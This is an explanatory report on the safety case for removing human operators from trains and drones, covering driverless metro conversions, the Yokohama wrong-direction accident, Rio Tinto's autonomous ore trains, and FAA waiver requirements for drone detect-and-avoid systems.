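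Operating experience can't show that the metro's failure rate is as low as one in a billion hours. If a trial has no failures, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true hourly rate is below three divided by the number of hours. The metro would therefore need three billion hours without a failure, which would take its 100 trains 5,000 years. The same limit applies to any claim based on failure-free trips, flights or AI tasks.

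Software adds a difficulty because it doesn't wear out at a steady rate. If a programmer makes a mistake in the braking calculation, all 100 trains have it from the first day, and it takes effect whenever the right circumstances occur. The standards deal with this by requiring stricter specification, testing and independent review at higher integrity levels. A level 4 rating for software therefore means that its developers used very demanding methods, not that anyone has measured a failure rate of once in a hundred million hours.

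### As good as which driver?

The Office of Rail and Road sets an "at least as good as" standard for replacing people. The standard seems modest and sensible, but applying it requires finding out how well those people did the job.

Accident records show how often drivers failed to prevent a collision but not how often they succeeded, and a railway that removes its drivers stands to lose those successes. Suppose that 20 people a year end up on a metro's tracks in front of a train, and drivers stop in time for eight of them. The accident statistics show the other 12. The eight successful stops may appear in a near-miss report, in a driver's memory or nowhere.

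Railway records contain too few rare events to give reliable rates. If a metro has had one serious train fire in ten years, the true long-term rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400 years to one in two years. Nobody can tell from that record whether the staff on board handled fires well. Railways can supplement the records with simulator trials or with human reliability analysis, in which specialists start from typical error rates for a kind of task and adjust them for factors such as fatigue and time pressure. But drivers in a simulator know that something is about to happen, and the adjustments depend heavily on the specialists' judgement. The resulting estimate of human performance is much less certain than the "one in a billion" figure it is compared with appears to be.

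The railway also has to decide which driver to use as the baseline for a driverless system. If a line first moves to GoA2 and its drivers become less attentive, a system compared with those drivers has a lower standard to meet. A railway could avoid this by using a baseline from before any automation.

The regulator says that the railway as a whole must be as good and, elsewhere in the same guidance, that the functions that pass from people to equipment must be. These two tests can produce different results. Suppose the metro above installs platform doors, so that only two people a year reach the track instead of 20, but its new detector is too slow to save either of them. Collisions fall from 12 a year to two, so the railway as a whole is far safer. But if the function is "see a person on the track and stop", performance has dropped from eight successes in 20 to none in two. If the function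 is "avoid hitting people", as in the table of basic functions, the doors count towards it and the new system is better on both tests.

French law applies a safety test to the system as a whole, under a principle called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, or "overall at least equivalent"). A 2017 decree on guided public transport requires the overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties to be at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of comparable systems. EN 50126 describes a similar principle. The metro with platform doors would pass easily, because under GAME a large improvement in one place can outweigh a loss in another.

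That freedom is useful because a strict function-by-function test could let 12 people a year keep dying while engineers perfected a detector. But a metro might also save ten people at the platform edge and leave wheelchair users with a much slower way out of a burning train, and still reduce the total risk. The British regulator rules out that particular trade by setting a separate standard for evacuation. However many lives the platform doors save, the evacuation plan for an unattended train must be at least as effective at keeping control and getting people out promptly as having staff on board.

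A comparison of averages also doesn't show how harm is distributed. A hundred drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning, but a faulty software update could affect every train before anybody understands what has gone wrong. Two systems with the same expected number of deaths could therefore differ greatly in how many people die on their worst day, and "at least as good as" doesn't specify whether to compare expected deaths or worst days.

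On its own, the standard would also be too lenient, because it requires nothing beyond what people already achieve. A railway that matched human drivers would meet it even if it could halve its collisions at modest cost. British law requires more. The Office of Rail and Road tells railways to eliminate risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means that a company must keep reducing them until the cost, time and trouble of doing so are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Human performance is then the minimum, and the company may have to do considerably better. GAME can also become stricter as more lines run unattended, because a new line increasingly has to match other automated railways instead of a driver.

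None of these choices has an obviously correct answer, so a railway that waits until it has seen its test results can pick a baseline that favours the new system. ROGS helps prevent this by involving the independent verifier in setting the criteria while the design can still change. At that stage, the railway could write down which drivers, functions and years it will compare, and what result would make it keep the driver in the cab.

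## What happened on railways that removed their drivers?

Most unattended metros were built to run without drivers. Other railways can learn more from conversions, because the operator has to remove drivers from a line while passengers are still using it. Nuremberg and Paris have both done this, and each ran driven and unattended trains on the same tracks for more than a year before withdrawing the last driver.

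### Driven and driverless trains on one line

Nuremberg opened a new unattended line, the U3, in June 2008. Its trains shared a tunnel through the city centre with those of the U2, an older line that still had drivers, so passengers on the same platform might board either kind. The operator then converted the U2 in stages and finished in January 2010. It used sensors rather than platform doors to monitor the track beside each platform and stop approaching trains if somebody falls onto it. The state's technical supervisory authority, which oversees metros under Germany's federal regulations for trams and underground railways, approved the system.

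Paris installed platform doors on Line 1, which dates from 1900, while drivers were still running the trains. Unattended trains began running alongside driven ones in November 2011, and the last driven train left the line in December 2012. The operator converted Line 4 in the same order. Unattended trains first carried passengers there in September 2022, and the conversion finished around the end of 2023. In France, the prefect, the state's local representative, authorises such a system based on a safety file, with advice from a national technical service. The authorisation covers the trains, signalling and platform equipment together.

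Installing the platform doors before removing the driver mattered because the doors replaced part of the driver's work. Nuremberg left its platforms open, so it had to rely on detecting people after they fell onto the track.

Glasgow's Subway is at an earlier stage. Its new trains began carrying passengers, with drivers on board, in December 2023. In July 2024 the Office of Rail and Road still described unattended capability as something the upgrade programme "aims to provide". Glasgow's experience by then covered only the preparation for unattended running.

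### An iron ore railway with level crossings

The mining company Rio Tinto carries iron ore across Western Australia on a network with about 1,700 kilometres of track. *Regulator approval process for autonomous heavy haul freight trains in Australia* (Doggett, 2018) describes a train in its driverless system, AutoHaul. The train has 240 wagons, is 2.4 kilometres long, weighs 35,500 tonnes and runs on unenclosed track. Some of the level crossings are passive, meaning they have signs but no lights or barriers to warn road users of a train.

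Doggett was an executive director at the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR), which approved the system. The regulator first allowed a single movement in a yard, then a series of journeys in a controlled environment. The plan had four steps: passive, driver assist, attended and driverless. Trains began running in autonomous mode in early 2017 with a driver on board to monitor them, according to Sharecast's *Rio gets green light for driverless trains in Australia's Pilbara* (2018). Rio Tinto (2018) announced on 18 May 2018 that it had received accreditation for autonomous operation and would introduce the trains across the network in phases.

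The move from attended to driverless running led to "robust internal debates" at the regulator, ONRSR, which had no precedent to follow. It concentrated on whether Rio Tinto had the competence and capacity to manage the risks and carry out its proposed safety management system, much as Britain's regulator does. ONRSR also considered the level crossings, the protection of people working on the track, staff training, the collision detection system, and whether the people who had to keep the system running would gain the knowledge to maintain it. Doggett records that the full approval came "with Conditions" but doesn't list them, so his presentation doesn't show which of these concerns became binding limits.

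By the time of the approval, Rio Tinto's trains had covered more than three million kilometres in autonomous mode. Mining Weekly's *Rio gets accreditation for AutoHaul* (2018) reported that about 65% of all train kilometres were autonomous by the end of March 2018. Even if the trains had no serious accident in those three million kilometres, that record could show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below one per million kilometres, or about one every five months at the pace they had been running.

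The early trials also had drivers on board. If a driver noticed a truck stuck on a crossing and braked, the journey counted toward the total distance just as an uneventful one did.

Autonomous trains have derailed since the approval. Headlines on Mining Monthly's *Australian Transport Safety Bureau* page include a September 2022 derailment in which 20 wagons at the rear of an autonomous train came off the track. Automation may have played no part, because a broken wheel or rail can derail a driven train too.

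Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a train hit another that had broken down about 80 kilometres from the town of Karratha. Reuters' *Rio Tinto says an iron ore train derailed* (2024) reported damage to 22 wagons and three locomotives, with no injuries. Rio Tinto said an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons, but ONRSR said that, according to reports, a recovery train had hit the ore train it was sent to rescue. MQWorld reported that the moving train was loaded with ore and heading to a port, which fits Rio Tinto's account better.

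The Mining and Energy Union blames the accident on an "on-site" override, a command for use when a crew drives a recovery locomotive up to a disabled train. According to the union, controllers sent the command to a loaded autonomous train by mistake, even though a supervisor had to check and approve it first. A driver on that train would have had 30 seconds to respond before the brakes came on. AMSJ's *Mining giant's safety systems 'catastrophically failed' says industry* reported that, according to the union, Rio Tinto had introduced the override after an earlier collision. If so, a safeguard added after one accident contributed to a later one.

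Rio Tinto disputes the union's conclusion. In Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*, a company spokesman said its reviews had given it confidence in the signalling, AutoHaul and operating procedures. The company also said nobody was near the collision, but the union said workers repairing the disabled train had to flee after a mayday call.

The union's account is still an allegation, because no official finding has settled the matter. It is plausible, since it describes a command designed for crewed trains reaching a train with no crew. Australia's transport accident investigator decided not to pursue the case, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*, which left the investigation by the rail regulator, ONRSR. ONRSR's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) doesn't list the collision among its key investigations.

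### Why a train in Yokohama ran the wrong way

A part designed for ordinary trains also contributed to an accident on the Kanazawa Seaside Line in Yokohama, for which investigators published a full explanation. The 10.8-kilometre line opened with drivers in 1989, introduced automatic driving with crew on board in 1992, and removed the crew in 1994.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes a five-car train that left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction on 1 June 2019. It departed on time, at 20:15, and about eight seconds later hit the buffers at the end of the track at 25 km/h. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously, which in Japanese accident reports means they needed more than 30 days of treatment.

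Two cables control which way the train's motors turn. Current in the F cable means outbound, away from Shin-Sugita, and current in the R cable means inbound. If neither cable carries current, the motor controller keeps the last direction it received.

The F cable had probably been touching a steel part of the car's frame since the manufacturer built the train. Vibration wore away the cable's insulation until the cable shorted against the steel and broke, less than an hour before the accident. In that time, the train finished the journey it was on and completed another with no apparent problem.

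| Departure | F cable | R cable | Direction the motors used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:15, outbound | Broke during the journey | No current | Outbound, from memory | Correct |
| 19:43, inbound | Broken | Current | Inbound, from the R cable | Correct |
| 20:15, outbound | Broken | No current | Inbound, from memory | Wrong way |

Before the last departure, equipment at the station sent the train an instruction to go outbound and checked the train's reply. The reply was "outbound", but it came from a different pair of cables, which set which end of the train counts as the front. Those cables were working, so the reply matched the instruction and the station equipment let the train leave.

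The train therefore had positive confirmation before it moved, as the British regulator's guidance requires. But that confirmation showed the direction one circuit had selected, while the motors took their direction from another circuit.

Once the train was moving, a device for detecting backward movement should have applied the brakes. It compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction command on the F and R cables, but neither cable carried any current, so there was no command to compare. The manufacturer had designed the device for a train that rolls back slowly when starting on a slope, and had assumed that the direction command would be correct.

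The protection at the end of the track failed because the signalling system was using the antenna in the car that should have been leading. The train was running backwards, so that antenna was at the rear, over track where the speed limit was still 40 km/h. When the other end of the train hit the buffers, the antenna was still 86 millimetres short of the protected section. Even if it had reached that section, the equipment would have needed another half a second to recognise the new signal.

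The two controllers on duty had received no alarm before departure. They learned of the accident from an emergency brake indication, a passenger's call from the train and a message from station staff.

A driver would probably have prevented the collision. The train travelled 24.5 metres before it hit the buffers, which implies an acceleration of about one metre per second squared. If its brakes could slow it at the same rate, a driver who noticed the platform moving the wrong way and began braking four seconds after the start would have stopped the train after about 16 metres, more than eight metres short of the buffers.

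### How the hazard escaped the analysis

Checking that the train moves in the intended direction is so basic to driving that it's easy to leave off a list of safety functions. Drivers do it without being asked. The table of twelve basic functions in IEC 62267 has no separate row for it. An engineer could place the check under "ensure safe starting conditions" or "supervise the status of the train", but would have to think of it first.

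The Japan Transport Safety Board points out that a railway can expect a train's crew to notice something abnormal and stop, but on an unattended train the system as a whole has to detect it. The designers of the Yokohama trains had adopted equipment from ordinary railways without adding enough to replace the crew's role in detecting faults.

Both parts of the faulty circuit had a good record on other trains. The line's older trains had a similar cable arrangement, but their motor controllers had no memory, so a broken direction cable would have left the train unable to move. Ordinary trains have motor controllers with a memory, but their circuits generally block the power command unless there is also a direction command. The new trains combined the older trains' cable arrangement with the ordinary trains' type of controller, so they had neither protection.

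The companies had many opportunities to find this problem. The operator and the vehicle manufacturer held 32 design review meetings, and another 31 meetings included the equipment makers. But the companies disagreed about who was responsible for what. The operator thought the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the whole train's design. The manufacturer thought the equipment makers were responsible for the safety of their own devices, and it said they had withheld some details as trade secrets.

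The companies also understood some parts differently. The vehicle manufacturer believed that the motor controller used its memory only for braking. The controller's maker had designed it to use the memory for driving as well, and assumed that another circuit would check the direction first. The vehicle manufacturer considered the backward-movement detector an important protection against collisions, while the detector's maker considered it a secondary function. Each company's view was reasonable for the trains it knew, but nobody had compared their assumptions.

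Official approval didn't expose the problem either. The operator applied to the governor of Kanagawa Prefecture in October 2009 to change the design of its vehicles and received approval that December. The train in the accident then ran for about 522,000 kilometres before its cable broke. Those kilometres showed that the train worked with an intact cable, but they provided almost no evidence of what it would do with a broken one.

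The investigators recommend working through faults systematically, for example by taking each component in turn and asking what happens if it fails. Doing this for the F cable would have shown that the train might leave a terminus in the wrong direction. Japanese manufacturers had seldom done this kind of analysis for domestic railways. They had relied on experience with earlier designs, which included no case of an unattended train running backwards. But six other Japanese operators of unattended lines had systems that guarded against this by comparing several sources of information about direction and keeping the train still if the sources disagreed.

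After the accident, the operator made the train report its direction from the cables the motors use. It changed the software so the motors run only when exactly one of the two cables carries current, and so the emergency brake comes on if the train moves with no direction command. It also protected the wiring on all its trains of that type and carried out a hazard analysis, which found no further safety problems. The vehicle manufacturer revised its wiring instructions and inspections.

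Because the trains still had driving controls, the operator had a temporary replacement for automatic running ready within days. It tested manual operation overnight on 3 June as a way to reopen the line, then tested the modified automatic system in late August before returning to unattended running.

The transport ministry met all seven operators of unattended lines within a week and later told them to analyse brake failures in the same systematic way. The Japan Transport Safety Board recommended that the ministry instruct railways and manufacturers to agree who is responsible for the whole system and identify the hazards before design begins, then check the finished design against those hazards.

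In 2021, an earthquake derailed a train on another automated Japanese line. About ten minutes later, a controller switched the power back on to move the train to a nearby station by remote control. An electrical fault followed, producing sparks and smoke under the floor. Staff beside the train could have seen that it had derailed, but the controller was working from a distance. The British regulator requires unattended trains to detect their own derailment, which addresses this kind of situation.

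### What accident figures can and can't show

A low accident rate on unattended metros is weak evidence that removing drivers makes a railway safer. These lines are usually newer than driven ones, and many have platform doors and tracks that no other traffic can enter. These differences would reduce accidents even if the trains had drivers.

Comparing one line before and after conversion removes some of these differences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing drivers. On Paris Line 1, a fall in the number of people hit by trains between 2005 and 2015 would combine the effects of the platform doors, the new trains and the drivers' departure. The period when the doors were in place but drivers still ran every train would be a fairer baseline, but it lasted less than a year, which is too short to measure rare accidents.

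Mixed running, in which driverless and driven trains share a line, allows another comparison, because both kinds of train serve the same stations and passengers. But the driven trains in Paris and Nuremberg were also older, so a difference in door injuries might come from the doors rather than the absence of a driver. Serious accidents are so rare that a year of mixed running might produce none on either kind of train.

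National totals are even less useful. ONRSR's annual report counts 6,180 notifiable occurrences in Australia in the year to June 2025, but that total combines driven and driverless trains. In April 2025, a driverless Sydney Metro train left Chatswood station with a door open and reached 99 km/h before it stopped in a tunnel. The report also mentions an open carriage door on The Ghan, a long-distance train, while it was moving with staff on board. Having staff on a train doesn't rule out this kind of failure, so the Sydney incident alone isn't enough reason to blame automation.

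In Sydney, the regulator's inquiry covered what people did as well as the equipment, even though the train had no driver. The regulator examined the interlock that should stop a train from applying power with a door open, the procedure for isolating a door, staff training, and how operational staff communicated with one another.

Accident figures are better suited to testing a railway as a whole, as the French GAME principle does, but a good overall result can hide a gap in the railway's safeguards. The Kanazawa line had run without crews for 25 years before an accident caused by a missing check injured 17 people.

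Records of near misses would be more useful for assessing individual functions. A railway could count how often its obstacle detectors stop a train, how many of those stops were necessary, and how often a camera shows an obstacle that the detectors missed. To compare this with how drivers performed, it would need similar records from before it removed them.

### Why main lines are still at the demonstration stage

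AutoHaul shows that trains can run without drivers on a long, open railway, but one company runs that railway and the trains carry ore. A public main line carries passenger and freight trains from many companies, often with equipment from different suppliers. As of 2026, European work on driverless main-line and regional trains is still at the demonstration stage.

Europe has had a common specification for automatic main-line driving with a driver on board, at GoA2, since 2023. For driverless operation, at GoA3 and GoA4, Gurnik and colleagues worked from draft requirements that did not fully specify how a train locates itself and recognises its surroundings, and they used interim solutions to fill the gaps. A railway could demonstrate such a train, but it would struggle to complete a safety case against requirements that may still change.

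The existing European train control system works out a train's position mainly by measuring how far it has travelled since it passed a marker on the track. This may not be accurate enough for unattended running, so the Czech demonstrator adds satellite positioning and motion sensors. The readings from the new equipment have to match the train's digital map, because a driverless train with the wrong position could check for a level crossing in the wrong place.

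Equipment from different suppliers must also be interchangeable. The Czech project tests whether digital maps from two manufacturers give the driving system consistent information. A metro operator can avoid much of this work by buying one integrated system for one line. The work is necessary because devices that each do what their makers intended can still fail in combination, as they did in Yokohama when they sent the train the wrong way.

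The Czech team planned laboratory tests, then integration on its railcar, and then trials on the line in early 2026. In one scenario, the sensors detect an obstacle and the train has to brake to a stop. Such trials can reveal faults and show that the parts work together, but they can't establish how often the system misses real obstacles. If it detected 100 staged obstacles in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, even for obstacles like those in the test. Real obstacles, such as a fallen tree in fog or a cow behind a hedge, might be much harder to detect.

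## What must replace a drone pilot's eyes before the FAA grants a waiver?

A train can brake and wait when it detects an obstacle, but a drone has to get out of an aeroplane's way, and the aeroplane may come from any direction at three times the drone's speed. To fly a drone out of sight, an operator has to show the FAA what will detect the aeroplane in time when nobody on the ground is watching.

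### What a pilot does by looking

Section 107.31 of the federal aviation regulations requires the pilot of a small drone to be able to see it throughout the flight (eCFR, *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2016, as of June 2026). The pilot may wear glasses or contact lenses but can't rely on binoculars or a camera feed. A visual observer may watch the drone instead, but the pilot must still be able to see it.

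The section also requires the pilot to use their sight to know where the drone is, tell its height, direction and attitude (how it is tilted), watch for other aircraft and hazards, and make sure the drone doesn't endanger anyone's life or property. The law therefore already lists a large part of what a drone pilot does by looking, whereas researchers had to interview and observe Helsinki's metro drivers to find out much of what they did.

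Other rules depend on eyesight without mentioning it. Under section 107.37, a drone must give way to every other aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of one unless it is "well clear". Under section 107.15, a pilot who has reason to know that the drone is no longer safe to fly may not continue the flight. A pilot who can see the drone may notice it wobbling or trailing smoke, but one who can't see it learns of a fault only if the equipment reports it.

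In FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023), the agency asks applicants how they will replace each of these functions.

| What the pilot does by looking | Section | What the FAA wants to know about a flight out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Knows where the drone is and where it is going | 107.31 | How will the pilot know its position, altitude and movement at every moment? |
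| Sees other aircraft | 107.31, 107.33 | What will detect them, at what distance, and has it proved reliable in this environment? |
| Gives way | 107.37 | What will the drone do, and how far away must the other aircraft be when it starts? |
| Watches the ground | 107.31, 107.39 | How will the pilot avoid flying over people, or why is the drone safe above them? |
| Notices bad weather | 107.49, 107.51 | How will the operator know the weather along the whole route? |
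| Notices a fault | 107.15 | What will alert the pilot, and what happens next? |

A waiver of section 107.31 removes only the duty to see the drone, which must still give way to other aircraft. The FAA can also waive the duty to give way, but the applicant would have to explain how the pilots of all crewed aircraft will detect the drone and know that they must yield to it. That would be difficult, because helicopter pilots struggle to spot a drone in time even when they know one is nearby, according to the FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*.

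### The test for a waiver

The FAA's planned general rule for flights beyond line of sight was still under review on 3 December 2026, AVweb reported, so operators under Part 107 needed individual waivers. Under section 107.200, the FAA may grant a waiver if it finds that the operation "can safely be conducted under the terms of that certificate of waiver". The section does not define "safely" with a failure rate, such as the one failure in a billion hours that European railways use for some equipment. The applicant must describe the operation completely and justify the claim that it is safe. The FAA can add its own limits, which the operator must obey.

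Section 107.205 lists the rules that a waiver can set aside, including those on line of sight, observers, giving way, flying over people, and one pilot flying several drones. A waiver cannot set aside the ban on careless or reckless flying, the ban on flying so close to another aircraft that the drone creates a collision hazard, or the pilot's duty to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. These rules apply however far away the pilot is.

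Part 107 doesn't require an observer, so a waiver of the observer rule is of little use by itself. The FAA tells applicants to request it together with a waiver of another section.

The FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for a flight that carries someone else's property for payment. A power company could therefore get a waiver to inspect its lines with a drone the pilot can't see, but not to deliver a customer's parcel along the same route for a fee.

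This is why delivery firms use other parts of aviation law. Part 107 does not cover air carrier operations or flights under an exemption from section 44807 of the US transport code. An air carrier certificate approves a company to carry people or goods for payment, and the FAA examines the company's organisation, training and maintenance. A section 44807 exemption can allow the company to use a drone that lacks the usual airworthiness certificate. Operators seeking permission under Part 91, the general flight rules, also apply separately, using a form described in the FAA's *Instructions for the Certificate of Waiver or Authorization*.

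### From an application to a waiver

Suppose a company wants to inspect 40 kilometres of power line across farmland, with the pilot in an office and no observers. The company first states its operating conditions. In *Part 107 Waivers*, the FAA suggests providing a detailed map and asks about the maximum height, nearby airspace and what lies below the route. It also asks about the drone's size, weight, speed and range, how the drone stays on its route, and how the company trains its pilots. The company might propose using one model of drone, in daylight, within 15 metres of the line.

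The applicant next lists the hazards. FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, written around 2021, says that evaluators consider how severe and how likely each hazard's effects are, before and after the applicant's safeguards. The applicant must support each claimed improvement with reasons and data, and predict the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place (the residual risk).

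One hazard is losing the radio link, after which many drones fly home by themselves. A pilot at the site could see whether a road or pylon was in the way. With the pilot in an office, the company has to plan the return in advance. It might program the drone to follow the power line back, so a crash on a road is less likely, and add a parachute to make any impact less severe. The residual risk is that the drone leaves its route and the parachute fails, or that the drone lands on someone anyway.

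US rules require some radio devices to accept interference from others. The FAA says operators should not rely on such a device for a safety-critical message, such as a command to turn away from another aircraft.

The visibility rule is also less useful when the pilot is far from the drone. Section 107.51 requires at least three statute miles (4.8 kilometres) of visibility, measured from the control station. If the pilot's office is 30 kilometres from the drone, the air at the office could be clear while the drone flies into fog. The company therefore has to explain how it will find out about the weather along the route.

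The FAA also asks whether the pilot will get a visible and audible warning if the detection system fails or degrades. Without one, the pilot could assume no aircraft are nearby when the receiver has failed. If the drone avoids other aircraft automatically, the applicant must explain what protects the system from "undesired behavior".

If an application doesn't identify hazards and ways to reduce them, the FAA will refuse it for insufficient information. The FAA aims to decide within 90 days. It may ask for more information, and it cancels the application if the applicant doesn't reply within 30 days.

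According to the FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver*, applicants can upload a description of their operation, and automated tools will use its first 150 pages to draft answers to the safety questions. Applicants are supposed to check these drafts before submitting them. This saves work, but a fluent answer doesn't show that anyone has tested the equipment. Police forces and other public safety organisations upload a signed declaration and a checklist instead of answering the questions.

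With a waiver, the FAA mainly approves an operation rather than a drone. It does not approve the drone or its software unless the drone has been through type certification, the process for approving an aircraft's design. It also doesn't approve the applicant's manuals, although it may read excerpts as evidence.

The conditions narrow the approval. An applicant who wants to fly at night but doesn't explain how it will reduce the extra risk may get permission for daylight only. The FAA limits some waivers to uncontrolled airspace and forbids the holder to combine them with other waivers. For the power line, it might also require the drone to stay within 15 metres of the wires and to land if its detection system fails. If the company breaks the terms of its waiver, it may be violating the rule that the FAA waived.

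### Observers along the route

The most direct way to replace the pilot's eyes is with human observers. They can stand along the route so that one of them can always see the drone. Alternatively, they can watch only the sky, and the drone stops its work when an aircraft appears.

FAA evaluators assume that an observer generally notices an approaching aircraft when it is about 1.5 statute miles (2.4 kilometres) away. The observer then needs at least 10 to 20 seconds to identify it, work out where it is going and tell the pilot. The pilot still has to choose a manoeuvre, and the drone has to complete it.

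The FAA gives an example in which all this takes 30 seconds, but the agency mixes up statute and nautical miles. An aircraft at 120 knots covers one nautical mile in 30 seconds. The agency subtracts this from a detection distance of 1.5 statute miles and concludes that the drone can fly up to half a nautical mile (0.93 kilometres) from the observer. The correct distance is 2.41 − 1.85 = 0.56 kilometres. An operator who copied the example would let the drone fly about two-thirds farther from the observer than the FAA's assumptions allow.

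With a range of 0.56 kilometres in each direction, each observer can cover just over 1.1 kilometres of line, so the company would need about 36 of them for its 40-kilometre route, or a smaller team that keeps moving. Using observers is reasonable for inspecting one field or the far side of a building, but on a long power line they would cost the company much of what it hoped to save.

### Flight close to structures

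The company could instead fly the drone within a few metres of a power line, where crewed aircraft rarely go. Operators call this shielded flight, and the FAA also calls it masking or shadowing. Like the fence along an unattended railway, it makes a collision less likely.

A power line is a weaker barrier than a fence, because nothing stops a crop-spraying plane or a helicopter from flying near it. Around 2021, the FAA treated shielding as a way to meet fewer aircraft, but still expected the operator to detect any that appeared and give way. In its 2023 questions, the FAA put shielding in the section on detect and avoid, and asked what criteria define it and what the drone's safe states are. The agency seems to have become more open to shielding as a way to avoid aircraft, but an applicant still has to explain why the airspace next to the structure is safer.

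Shielding counts as a safety measure only while the drone stays close to the structure, including in an emergency. Many drones that lose their radio link climb to a preset height before flying home. On this route, that would take the drone away from the structure while the pilot could not control it. Landing beside the line might be a safer response, if nobody is standing underneath.

### What ADS-B can't detect

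Detect and avoid replaces the lookout with equipment. The most common kind uses Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with an ADS-B transmitter broadcasts its GPS position, along with its altitude and speed, at least once a second. A receiver on the drone or the ground picks up the signal, and the pilot or the drone's software can then steer away. Operators told GAO they can detect aircraft this way from a few miles away.

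A drone's pilot can detect an aeroplane through ADS-B even when the aeroplane's pilot does not know the drone is there, because drones under Part 107 may not broadcast their position by ADS-B without special authorisation. One reason for the restriction is that large numbers of drones could overload the frequency.

An ADS-B receiver can't detect an aircraft that doesn't broadcast, and hills can block the signal at low altitude. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without one outside airspace where it's required. The FAA can also let aircraft on sensitive government missions stop broadcasting. Many of these aircraft fly at the same heights as drones, and according to FAA guidance, most collisions between drones and other aircraft have happened below 500 feet.

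This is why the FAA wants separate results for aircraft that broadcast their position and those that don't. Suppose a receiver detects every aircraft with a transmitter and none without. In a region where four in five aircraft broadcast, it would detect 80% of them all. Along a farmland route where half the aircraft are crop dusters with no transmitter, it would detect only 50%. It would miss a crop duster without a transmitter in either place, while the company's former observer would have had a chance of seeing it.

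GAO found that most waivers for flights beyond line of sight use ADS-B to detect and avoid other aircraft. That could be sensible on a shielded route, where few aircraft are likely to appear. An ADS-B receiver alone would not be enough where aircraft that don't broadcast their position are common.

Other sensors can fill part of the gap, and the FAA has approved each main type for at least one operator. Cameras can cover every direction but may confuse aircraft with birds. Microphones can identify engines and propellers by sound, and work best in quiet, remote places. Ground radar works at night but may have a short range and is hard to move, so it suits a fixed site better than a long power line. These assessments come from GAO's interviews with manufacturers, operators and researchers, some of whom have products to sell.

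Pilots' groups want drones to carry ADS-B and a second kind of sensor, which would help if GPS were jammed. ADS-B depends on GPS, and many drones also navigate by it, so jamming could leave a pilot unsure of both the drone's position and the other aircraft's. A camera or radar would still detect the aircraft. One objection is that the added equipment makes a drone heavier, so it does more damage if it hits something.

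### How early is early enough?

Suppose an aeroplane flying at 120 knots, or about 62 metres a second, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second are heading straight towards each other. They close at 82 metres a second. If it takes 20 seconds to detect the aeroplane, choose a response and complete it, the distance between them will shrink by 1,640 metres in that time.

The drone should also keep some separation. Part 107 puts no distance on "well clear", so assume the operator chooses 2,000 feet, or 610 metres. The required detection range is then

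82 × 20 + 610 = 2,250 metres,

or about 2.2 kilometres.

An observer beside the drone who notices the aeroplane at 2.4 kilometres would just meet this. A camera with a range of 1.5 kilometres would fall short, leaving (1,500 − 610) ÷ 82, or about 11 seconds, which an observer could use up just identifying the aeroplane and telling the pilot. Such a camera might be adequate if software reacted immediately, but not if a pilot had to look at a screen and decide.

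Twenty seconds may also be too short. A drone at the usual limit of 400 feet that descends at five metres a second needs 24 seconds to reach the ground. If the whole response takes 30 seconds, the required detection range rises to about 3.1 kilometres. Because a drone can detect an aircraft and still turn too late, the FAA judges a detect-and-avoid system by whether the drone ends up well clear of other aircraft.

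### How many near misses are acceptable?

Even a system with enough range will sometimes fail, and engineers measure how often with a risk ratio. They simulate many encounters with and without the system, then divide the number of near collisions with it by the number without it. If 100 encounters would end in a near collision without the system and 30 still do with it, the ratio is 0.30. The ratio is zero for a perfect system and one for a system that makes no difference. In one place, the FAA defines the ratio as collisions avoided divided by encounters, which would make a higher ratio better, but it also gives zero as the perfect score.

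For crewed aircraft, a near collision usually means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, according to *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a paper on urban air traffic. Engineers calculate a separate ratio for how often the drone fails to stay well clear.

The main standard for small drones is F3442, from the standards body ASTM. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reports that the 2020 edition required a near-collision ratio of no more than 0.30 for encounters with crewed aircraft that don't use ADS-B. In these encounters, a drone that only just met the standard would still have 30% as many near collisions as it would with no avoidance system.

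The ratio deliberately excludes the benefit of flying where few aircraft go. Suppose a drone would have 10 near collisions over a long period on an open route and 1 on a shielded route. With a ratio of 0.30, the expected numbers fall to 3 and 0.3. The effects of the two safeguards multiply, so an operator who counted the shielding again in the ratio would make the drone look safer than it is.

The visual acquisition study simulated crewed aircraft whose pilots look out for one another and found near-collision ratios between 0.004 and 0.24, so a drone at the 0.30 limit does worse than crewed aircraft did in any of the simulated cases. The study still concluded that the standard was at least as safe as crewed aircraft avoiding one another by sight, because it compared collisions rather than near-collisions. A small drone takes up less space than an aeroplane, so fewer of its near-collisions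 end in a collision.

Pilots' performance also varies, as train drivers' does. For ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), an FAA-funded project, researchers at Mississippi State University used eye tracking and test flights to study how well pilots spot other aircraft. Less experienced pilots often searched only a narrow part of the view. Using data from 137 pilots, the researchers simulated thousands of encounters. They argued that a small drone should do at least as well as two crewed aircraft together, since a crewed aircraft's pilot usually can't see the drone. The FAA was still reviewing the report in October 2025, so it is not agency policy.

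The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots. It assumes that a drone in typical airspace encounters a small crewed aircraft no more than once every four days on average. It does not cover birds, terrain or power lines, so the company in the example would need another way to keep its drone away from power lines. It also sets no safety threshold yet for avoiding other drones.

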